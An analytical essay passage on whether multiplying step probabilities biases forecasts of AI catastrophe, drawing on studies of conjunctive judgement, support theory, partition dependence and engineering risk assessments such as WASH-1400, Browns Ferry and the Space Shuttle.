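Other researchers asked people for numerical estimates. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations where success depends on choosing correctly at each of several stages, such as the legs of a journey. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people three discs, each partly black and with a spinning arrow, asked how likely it was that all three arrows would stop on black, and compared his results with those of Cohen and colleagues.

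| Chance of each of three events | Correct chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | – | 8% |

Fischhoff also described the disc problem as a lottery, and as a chemical leak from a landfill that reaches people and makes them ill, but this made little difference. In his main experiments, fewer than a quarter of the participants always estimated the chance of all three events happening as no higher than the chance of the least likely one.

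People seem to get these answers by averaging when they should multiply. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the less likely event, predicted most participants' estimates better than multiplication did. For two independent events with chances of 50% and 80%, this average is 56%, while the correct answer is 40%. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) found that people also tend to average the probabilities of events that can happen only once, which include every step towards an AI catastrophe.

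These findings suggest that someone who hears a story about an AI takeover and judges its probability as a whole may well give too high a figure. But a stepwise forecaster multiplies on paper, which removes the averaging and leaves only the mistakes in the individual steps. Nilsson and colleagues found a partial version of this effect when they let some participants see their own estimates of the single events while judging two together. These participants overestimated by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for those who had to rely on memory, and multiplication best described the judgments of nearly half of those who could see their estimates. So the compound-event experiments don't show that stepwise estimates avoid the multiple-stage fallacy.

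Stepwise estimates don't always favour low estimates of AI risk. The direction depends on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every step to happen. Fischhoff's participants put the chance of at least one success on twelve separate discs at 67%, when their own estimates for the discs implied 99.6%. If humanity survives only when a dozen things all go right, as Soares believes, people who don't work through the steps will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one goes wrong.

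In another of Fischhoff's tasks, people worked backwards from an overall probability, which is closer to what critics accuse stepwise forecasters of doing. He gave them three blank discs and asked them to colour in black areas so that all three arrows had a 25% chance of stopping on black. Each disc needed to be 63% black. People coloured in about 40%, which gives a 6% chance. When he asked for 12.5%, they coloured in roughly 20% of each disc instead of the required 50%, and the true chance was below 1%.

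A forecaster who has a rough total in mind and picks step probabilities that seem to suit it could make the same mistake as in the other tasks, but in reverse. Multiplying the steps would then understate what he believes. With the discs, anyone can measure the black areas to find the correct total. If a forecaster's gut estimate of AI catastrophe is 25% and his steps multiply to 6%, he knows that he has made a mistake somewhere, but he has nothing to measure that would show him where.

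### Spelling out the possibilities

A list of steps also changes what people think about while they choose the numbers. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and his colleague Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H against the evidence for its alternative A. If s stands for the strength of that evidence, or support, then

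judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Describing an event in more detail makes people think of more evidence for it, so the event seems more likely. This is called the unpacking effect. For example, one group of people put the chance that an American dies of natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart attack, 18% to cancer and 33% to all other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

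Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the list as a hint from the experimenter that the items on it matter. They asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit didn't come from the experimenter, so it couldn't be a hint, but the answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky extended the theory to descriptions that already name the parts. They suggested that people judging "A or B" may start from one of the two and adjust too little for the other.

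Under this formula, describing either outcome in more detail can change the judged probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a reader's support is 2 for catastrophe and 8 for no catastrophe, which gives a judged probability of 20%. A writer then describes several ways things could turn out well, such as testers catching the problem, regulators stepping in or companies holding back. If this raises the support for no catastrophe to 12, the judged probability falls to 2/14, or 14%. If the writer instead describes several routes to catastrophe and raises its support from 2 to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. Either shift can happen even if the writer says only true things that the reader already knew.

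A list of steps towards catastrophe mostly works like the first writer, because each step makes the reader think of ways it could fail. Carlsmith's discussion of alignment difficulty, for instance, listed testing, regulation, liability and fear of harm as reasons companies might not deploy a dangerous system. Sotala's four routes to a decisive advantage work like the second. This is a reason to distrust both formats a little, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. A short description can be the misleading one if it makes people forget real possibilities, as Fischhoff and two colleagues found with a diagram of reasons a car won't start.

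Later experiments found that unpacking an outcome into its causes can lower people's estimate of its likelihood instead of raising it, when each cause is listed with a small probability next to it. A list of routes to catastrophe may therefore make catastrophe seem more likely when written as prose than when presented as a table of probabilities.

### The pull towards equal chances

The way a forecaster divides up the possibilities can also directly change the probabilities they assign. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know, so with K options their answers lean towards 1/K. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. They found it was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

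A single yes-or-no question about whether Carlsmith's catastrophe will happen would pull the answer towards 50%. Six yes-or-no questions, one for each premise, would pull each answer towards 50% and their product towards 1/64, or 1.6%. A forecaster could also use one question with seven possible answers: the chain stops at the first premise, at the second, and so on up to the sixth, or all six come true. That would pull the probability that all six come true towards 1/7, or 14%. Someone with no opinion could therefore give the same event a probability of 50%, 1.6% or 14%, depending on the format.

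Giving a range for each step doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and both bounds still depended on the number of options. Every step after the first in a stepwise estimate is a conditional probability, and these have a similar problem. In *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox found evidence that people list the possible events, cross out those that new information excludes, and count what is left, so grouping the events differently changes the answer.

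Clemen and Ulu turned the idea into a simple model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008). In the model, the probability a person reports is a weighted average of their own belief and the share each option would get if all were equally likely. With two options and a weight of 70% on their own belief, someone who believes an event has a 90% chance reports 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%.

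Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, defend an account that leads to the same kind of formula from a different starting point. They think that people reason correctly about probability but make random errors when they read examples from memory. Suppose a person remembers many similar cases and misreads each one with probability d, counting a success as a failure or the reverse. If the true share of successes is P, the average answer is

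(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 15%, this again turns 90% into 78%, and 10% into 22%. Random errors pull the answers toward 50% because there are more successes to misread when P is high and more failures when it is low.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater suggested in 2020 that people imagine a small number of cases and then adjust the result towards 50%, because a small sample can mislead. One version of their rule is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), the formula behind Silver's revised 10 to 12% for Trump. If nine out of ten imagined cases succeed, the person reports 10/12, or 83%. This account and the one based on misreading memory predict almost the same averages for single events, so compression alone isn't enough to show which is right. But compression is a mistake only if it comes from misreading memory, since adjusting towards 50% is sensible for someone who has little to go on.

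The results of the first experiment by Nilsson and colleagues fit the noise formula well. Students watched a computer draw marbles from several boxes and then estimated how likely a marble from each box was to be solid-coloured. The last column shows the formula's values with d at 15%.

| True chance | Average estimate | Noise formula |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (two boxes) | 82% and 83% | 82% |
| 80% | 71% | 71% |
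| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 29% |

However, the averages would look much the same if a quarter of the students had lost track and answered 50% while everyone else was exactly right, so most students may not have compressed their estimates at all. The compression was also smaller in the second experiment, where students saw many more marbles. The average estimate for a box with an 85% chance was 78% in one group and 83% in the other.

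Nilsson and colleagues also found evidence against noise as an explanation of how people combine probabilities. If random errors made people rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, the least consistent students should have made this mistake most often. Instead, the six students who made it more than 90% of the time were the most consistent. This doesn't rule out noise in judgments of single events, which are the judgments a stepwise forecaster supplies.

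### When compression makes the total too low

Compression towards 50% doesn't always lower a stepwise estimate. The table applies the noise formula, again with d at 15%, to three events with true probabilities of 90%, 50% and 5%. A forecaster either judges each event directly or divides it into equal steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities.

| True chance | One question | Two steps | Three steps | Six steps |
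|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 66% | 56% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 35% | 21% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 9% | 7% | 4% |

Adding steps always lowers the estimate, as Yudkowsky said. For the 90% and 50% events, each extra step makes the estimate less accurate. But for the 5% event, the direct estimate is nearly four times too high because compression raises low probabilities, and using six steps brings the estimate much closer to the true probability. Compression pulls the product of n steps towards 1 in 2^n, the figure Soares warned about, so the product is too low if the true probability is above that figure and too high if it is below.

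A forecaster with this bias will do better answering directly if the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 50%, and better using steps if it is about 5%. So a critic of stepwise estimates can't use compression to choose between the methods without already having some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Compression and overconfidence

Much of the research on calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen, is about the opposite mistake. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value falls outside it about 30% of the time. A forecaster who is overconfident in this way will give likely steps probabilities that are too high, and multiplying them will make the overall probability too high.

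The same facts can produce either error, depending on the question. In one experiment, researchers used 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They asked one group to name values that left only a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond them. It lay beyond them 24% of the time, so what these people considered 90% likely happened 76% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and judged the chances themselves. They gave an average of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time, which means they gave 66% to outcomes that happened 74% of the time. Here is what six steps with the same errors would do to a product:

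| Group | Stated | Happened | Six steps as stated | Six steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a value | 90% | 76% | 53% | 19% |
| Judged a given value | 66% | 74% | 8% | 16% |

A stepwise forecaster's task looks more like the second group's, because the forecaster is given the step and only has to supply a probability. That supports the compression charge. But people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, and questions about future AI are hard. Nobody has tested forecasters on enough steps like Carlsmith's to say which tendency is stronger.

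Overconfidence can also make a total too low when the forecaster considers a step unlikely. The first group's 10%, for example, should have been 24%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave disempowerment only 5%, and if they were overconfident in the same way, their total was too low.

When Yudkowsky's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that overconfidence in badly thought-out models was a much bigger worry than underconfidence. Another replied that the charge is about overconfidence, since the method produces extreme totals, and a third noted that the method relies on underconfident steps. These claims are compatible, because underconfidence about each step can produce overconfidence that the whole sequence won't happen. If six steps each have a true chance of 75% and a cautious forecaster gives each one 60%, he gets a total of 5% when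 the correct answer is 18%.

If Carlsmith compressed his beliefs as strongly as the averages in the first marble experiment, undoing the compression would raise his total from 5.1% to 6%. The correction subtracts 15 points from each probability and divides the result by 0.7. His two premises at 65% rise to 71%, and incentives rise from 80% to 93%, but the two premises at 40% fall to 36%. The catastrophe premise would go above 100%, so he can't have compressed that one as much, and the new total generously counts it as certain.

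Compression of this kind can turn 90% into 78%, but it can't move a number across 50%. It therefore can't explain why Carlsmith gave 40% each for alignment difficulty and disempowerment when Soares gave 90% and 95%, and those two premises account for the largest part of their disagreement. Compression would matter much more for someone who shared Soares's beliefs about all six premises. If that person reported them with the same compression, the total would be 28% instead of 69%.

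## Fault trees and risk assessments of engineered systems

Engineers have long used stepwise estimates to predict how often reactors and rockets will fail. They can test many of the parts, and enough reactors and rockets have failed to show roughly how accurate some of the estimates were.

Engineers' main tool for assessing risk is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure of the whole system and works back to the component failures that could cause it. If the system fails only when several components fail together, the engineer joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, the engineer uses an OR gate and, when the failures are rare, roughly adds the probabilities. An event tree works forwards from a disturbance, such as a power cut, and gives each later development a conditional probability, so a single path through it is a stepwise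 estimate.

### Two pumps on one cable

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can keep it safe on its own. Each pump fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when operators need it. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that both pumps get their power through the same cable, which fails on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and that each pump still fails 1 time in 100 overall. The cable then causes a tenth of each pump's failures, and each pump fails for its own reasons about 0.9% of the time. The chance of losing both is

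0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108

or about 1 in 925. The first answer was too low by a factor of almost 11. Adding a third pump on the same cable makes the error much worse. The independent calculation now gives 1 in a million, but the true figure is still about 1 in 1,000.

If the plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average and needs a pump each time, a calculation that treats pump failures as independent gives one loss of cooling in 200,000 years. If the two pumps share a cable, the estimate is one in about 18,500 years.

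Testing the pumps would not reveal the mistake. Troffaes and Coolen, who analyse the same kind of two-component tree, note that engineers generally test components before assembling them. Such tests can correctly measure each pump's 1 in 100 chance of failure but miss the cable, because the pumps share it only once installed. A fault tree can easily include the cable as a separate failure, but only if someone realises that it matters.

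### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a fault tree leaves something out. They used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw this version, and others saw one of two shorter trees, each missing three of the named branches. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown.

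Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have added their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, along with those of professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The last column is the total that people with the full tree assigned to the omitted branches and "all other problems".

| Group | People | Given to "all other problems" | Needed to match the full tree |
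|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. This matters more for estimates of catastrophe, because it means leaving out causes can lower the estimated total probability as well as change how it is divided among the listed causes.

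Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same shortened tree moved 16%. The difference could be partly luck because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still adjusted too little.

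Researchers disagree about the cause. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations: that missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree to be reasonably complete. It found strong support for the first, some for the second and none for the third. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* argues that such explanations can't account for the whole effect, and points to people's tendency to give each branch an equal share. If all shares were equal, "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the shortened tree would together get 57% in the full tree, but "all other problems" would get only 25% in the shortened one.

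If that is right, the full tree isn't a neutral standard either, since listing small causes separately may lead people to overestimate them. The 46.8% that the students "should" have given comes from other students' answers, not from garage records. The experiment shows that the diagram affects the answers, but it doesn't show which diagram gives more accurate ones.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to safety engineering. In *NYTimes*, an email thread among safety engineers, Squair (2014) defended the experiment against Patrick Graydon, who had pointed out that the psychologists never asked anyone to check the tree. A regulator reads a tree to look for problems in it. Squair replied that a 2006 review of three published safety cases, one for a nuclear waste store and two for European airspace, had found omitted evidence in all three. Regulators had presumably approved them. Three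 cases are a small sample, but they come from real engineering work, where people had a reason to look for gaps.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Very low estimates of reactor risk predate attempts to calculate it. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission considered an accident in which a reactor suddenly loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. It polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

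The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) used fault trees and event trees instead. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen led the three-year project with Saul Levine of the Commission's staff. The study put the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Its summary described other accidents and natural disasters as about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor safety by 1975, the summary sounded much more certain than the limited data allowed.

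After the study drew heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but badly applied in parts of WASH-1400. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. The study had probably missed some accident sequences and dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which would make the figure too low. But it had also made cautious regulatory assumptions and had not accounted for plant staff improvising in an emergency, which would make the figure too high.

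The reviewers were certain, however, that the study had understated its uncertainty, which can make the reported risk too low. In an example from the NRC, an analyst is 90% sure that the true rate of core damage lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The middle estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the average is 2.7 times that, because the high possibilities raise it more than the low ones reduce it. If the range should have covered a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, with the same middle, the average would be about nine times the middle estimate. An analyst who reports the middle estimate and understates the uncertainty will therefore report too low a risk, unless the middle estimate is itself too high.

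### The Browns Ferry fire

In March 1975, seven months before the final version of WASH-1400 was published, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The electrical cables for the safety systems ran close together, in violation of separation rules, so the fire was a common cause of damage to all five emergency core cooling systems. An engineer who had multiplied five separate failure rates would have thought this practically impossible.

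The plant also had eleven relief valves to keep the pressure low enough to add water. Seven failed early in the fire and the other four after five and a half hours. Workers repaired valves in time and kept the core covered with water from a pump designed for another purpose. Lewis and colleagues concluded that people had saved the reactor, and that WASH-1400 had left this kind of improvisation out of most of its calculations.

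An appendix to WASH-1400 put the chance that the fire would have led to a meltdown at 1 in 300. Rasmussen's team treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event with an average delay of five and a half hours, which gave a 63% chance that they would fail sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the danger greater. The team had all the data on the valves but assumed the wrong mechanism. The four valves had failed together because they all used compressed air from the same tank, which ran out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the team's reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

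WASH-1400 treated fire as a negligible cause of meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that this was right. Later assessments supported them. In applications that owners filed for 20 American reactors between 2008 and 2013, fire contributed an average of about 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or about 70% of the estimated risk of core damage. WASH-1400's figure for all causes together was 5 in 100,000. The totals are similar although the studies differ on the main source of risk, possibly because plants had reduced other risks in the meantime. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that an analyst has found the right causes.

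WASH-1400's list of dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt. It correctly found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, at a time when regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules still didn't reflect this. Six months later, a minor disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a leak through a stuck valve. The operators repeatedly misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

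### Predicted and observed core damage

The accident record looks worse than WASH-1400's estimate, but how much worse depends on which accidents are counted. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, lists severe accidents at five commercial reactors in close to 15,000 reactor-years, with three at Fukushima and one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies 0.75 meltdowns in 15,000 reactor-years. Broader definitions of core damage add less famous accidents.

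| What counts as one accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with WASH-1400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site with a severe accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| A reactor with a severe accident | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| Core damage, broader definition | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 11 times |
| Core damage, highest count | about 11 | 1 in 1,400 | 14 times |

The highest rate, quoted by WISE, comes from testimony to the US Senate by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. More than 400 reactors have kept running since those counts without another meltdown, which brings the total close to 20,000 reactor-years and lowers all four rates by about a quarter.

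With so few accidents, chance could explain much of the gap between the predicted and observed rates. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years give a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes WASH-1400's figure. If that figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more separate accidents by now would be about 8%. Counting five independent meltdowns would make the study look much less accurate, but the three at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami cut the power to all three reactors.

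The NRC's more basic objection to such comparisons is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as if they had the same design and operating conditions, when they differ and owners have improved many of them after earlier accidents. WASH-1400 covered American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. American reactors have run for around 4,500 reactor-years, in which the study's rate predicts 0.2 meltdowns. There has been one partial meltdown, and at that rate the chance of at least one meltdown was about 20%. Two years after Three Mile Island, *WASH-1400* (1981) argued that the record of light-water reactors, the main American type, showed that the study's estimate couldn't be too low. That was too confident, but the American record alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

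The 1957 experts did worse than the fault trees, though the comparison is rough because the experts were thinking of American plants. Their estimate of one in a million per reactor-year implies 0.02 accidents with a major release of radioactivity in 20,000 reactor-years, but Chernobyl and Fukushima each had one. Theirs was the lowest estimate, and they reached it without multiplying any probabilities.

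### The Space Shuttle and Apollo

The Space Shuttle is a popular example of a risk assessment that went badly wrong. After Challenger broke apart following its launch in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report. He reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman said the managers' figure would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

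By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The second was Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'.

But there is no sign that the managers got their number by multiplying probabilities. In a safety analysis dated February 1985, almost a year before the accident, NASA officials wrote that for crewed flights they relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities, and that the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

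The figures based on past failures were much better. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who protected people on the ground during launches, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that great care might bring it just below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk from them would be twice as high. Feynman used a similar method for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission takes about 500 seconds, that comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The managers' figure for the engines was again 1 in 100,000.

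Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts produced a proper stepwise estimate. They used a detailed model of component failures, corrected with flight experience, to reconstruct the risk of earlier missions, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last. If anything, the early figure may be too high. NASA completed 24 flights before its first loss, and the chance of doing so would have been only 8% if the risk had stayed at 1 in 10.

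According to a well-known story about the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated in the early 1960s that NASA had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. NASA went on to attempt seven landings. Six succeeded, and the crew of the other mission, Apollo 13, got home safely. If the chance had been 5% each time, the odds against at least six successes would have been about ten million to one.

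The usual source for the story is a 1989 article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which reports the result without the probabilities behind it. The calculation may have been for an early design that engineers later improved. Without the steps of the calculation, nobody can tell whether dependence, poor data or something else made the result so low.

| Estimate | Figure | How people reached it |
|---|---|---|
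| Major reactor release, 1957 | about 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year | Poll of experts |
| Core meltdown, WASH-1400 | about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | Fault trees and event trees |
| Shuttle loss, managers | 1 in 100,000 per flight | Engineering judgment |
| Shuttle loss, later NASA model | 1 in 10, falling to 1 in 90 | Component failures and flight records |
| Apollo success, early 1960s | under 5% per mission | Reportedly a numerical risk assessment |

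The two estimates that proved most overoptimistic about safety, from the 1957 experts and the shuttle managers, were not stepwise, so a critic can't use the managers' 1 in 100,000 as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. But WASH-1400's estimate, which was stepwise, was probably also too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

### Barriers, missions and missing data

WASH-1400 and the Apollo story both show how multiplying probabilities can give too low an answer, but the errors have opposite effects on the estimated risk. An engineer who multiplies the chances that several barriers fail and overlooks a common cause underestimates the probability of disaster. Multiplying the chances that every part of a mission works may underestimate the probability of success, which makes the mission look too risky. For a mission with 100 critical steps, putting each step's reliability at 99% when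 it is 99.9% lowers the estimated chance of success from 90% to 37%.

Carlsmith's premises resemble the barriers, because safeguards have to fail one after another before a catastrophe. The conditions that Soares thought humanity must meet resemble the mission steps. If both made the engineers' mistake, Carlsmith's method would understate the risk and Soares's would overstate it.

Ignoring dependence could not cause as large an error in Carlsmith's estimate as in the pump example. However strongly events depend on each other, the chance that they all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. With two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100, ignoring dependence can make the answer too low by a factor of up to 100. If Carlsmith had given unconditional probabilities for all six premises, the right answer could be at most 40%, about eight times his 5.1%. He meant his numbers to be conditional,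 so the error should be smaller than that. Ignoring dependence causes the largest errors when each step is very unlikely, and most steps in AI estimates are not.

Omitted causes and wrong mechanisms are harder to limit in this way, but engineers had the great advantage of being able to learn from accidents. They learned from the Browns Ferry fire that they had underrated the risk of fire, and they could change both the plants and the calculations. Forecasters can learn from smaller AI failures, but they will never have a record of past existential catastrophes to correct their totals.

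Lewis and colleagues advised against using fault trees to calculate absolute probabilities when failure data are lacking, unless analysts could give sensible upper and lower limits or had enough technical expertise to supply believable numbers themselves. They still recommended drawing the trees to find out how accidents could develop, with a plain statement of what is unknown. An engineer who has to guess how often a new pump will fail has usually seen many similar pumps, but no one estimating the chance that people will regain control from a power-seeking AI system has ever seen that happen.

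## How stepwise forecasts have performed

The records of reactors and rockets are too few and too varied to show whether stepwise forecasts are usually too low. Testing this would require many stepwise forecasts, collected without regard to how they turned out, along with direct forecasts of the same events.

About 100 forecasts would be enough to detect a large error. Suppose forecasters multiply the probabilities of each event's stages and get 2% for each of 100 unrelated events. If 2% is right, the chance that six or more of the events happen is less than 2%. If the true figure is 10%, that chance is 94%.

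Nobody seems to have published such a set. The LessWrong writer who examined the correlations between Carlsmith's reviewers had repeatedly seen people claim that stepwise estimates are too low in practice, but had seen no good evidence for it. The closest substitute is experiments on whether people estimate better when they break a problem into parts.

### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroids, the number of packs each owner used and the share that was colour film. The researchers then calculated an answer from these estimates.

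The typical direct answer to the film question was wrong by a factor of 5 to 21, depending on the group of students. The answers built from parts were wrong by a factor of 2 to 7. Working from parts was significantly better in nine of 13 such comparisons and worse in one.

Armstrong later found that this had been too encouraging. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested ten questions on 280 people. Breaking a question into parts improved estimates for five of the six questions with answers in the millions or more, but worsened them for three of the four with smaller answers. The last two columns show the factor by which people were typically wrong.

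| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | From parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

People have little feeling for very large numbers, so estimating one from several familiar numbers can help a lot. It helps less when the parts are as hard to estimate as the whole, as they were in the question about Argentine immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors in the same direction, since multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high.

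They suggest that the same difficulty may apply to very small numbers, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that an American dies of botulism next year. If so, breaking up the problem should help most with tiny risks. A 5% or 50% chance of an AI catastrophe isn't nearly that small.

These experiments can't show that multiplying probabilities gives answers that are too low. In nine of the ten problems, the typical answer built from parts was higher than the typical direct answer, judging by the middle of each group's range. The parts often included a large number, such as the population of the United States, which could push the answer up. Probabilities in a chain are at most 100%, so another step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

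### Estimating probabilities

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) came closer to the right test in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. They had 36 people forecast real events, including combinations of events. For some combinations, participants gave both a direct estimate and the separate and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate one.

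The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones, either in calibration or in separating events that happened from events that didn't. Wright and colleagues concluded that people may judge complex combinations as well directly as by calculating from the parts. This counts against the idea that breaking up a forecast generally improves it. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's charge that stepwise estimates come out too low, because errors in either direction can make calibration poor.

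Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, got a more favourable result with a different method. They asked business students 32 general knowledge questions, and had them judge the answer to each one with the help of a related event. The basic formula for an event A and a related event B is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

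For example, a traveller might put the chance of fog at 30%, and the chance of a late flight at 80% with fog and 20% without it. The overall chance of a late flight is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%.

In two experiments, Kleinmuntz and colleagues found that probabilities calculated from estimates of their component parts were more accurate than direct estimates and varied less when people repeated the questionnaire. They attributed the improvement to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme answers.

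That result doesn't apply to a stepwise estimate. The fog calculation includes late flights on clear days, whereas a stepwise estimate would keep only the first term, 24%. The full formula is also an average, so the answer must lie between 20% and 80%, and adding more kinds of weather would not push it towards zero.

### How errors in the steps combine

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) works out how random errors in the parts affect the calculated probability. Whether the calculation reduces error depends on the size of those errors and how the parts are combined. Independent errors cancel when the parts are averaged but build up when they are multiplied. If each of six probabilities is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6.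 If all six are wrong by that factor in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about 3.

Random errors can also make most stepwise estimates too low without making them too low on average. Suppose two steps each have a true probability of 50%, but a forecaster is equally likely to write 30% or 70% for each. The four possible products are 9%, 21%, 21% and 49%. Three of them are below the correct 25%, but the average of all four is 25%. With six such steps, about two thirds of the products are too low, and the average is still correct.

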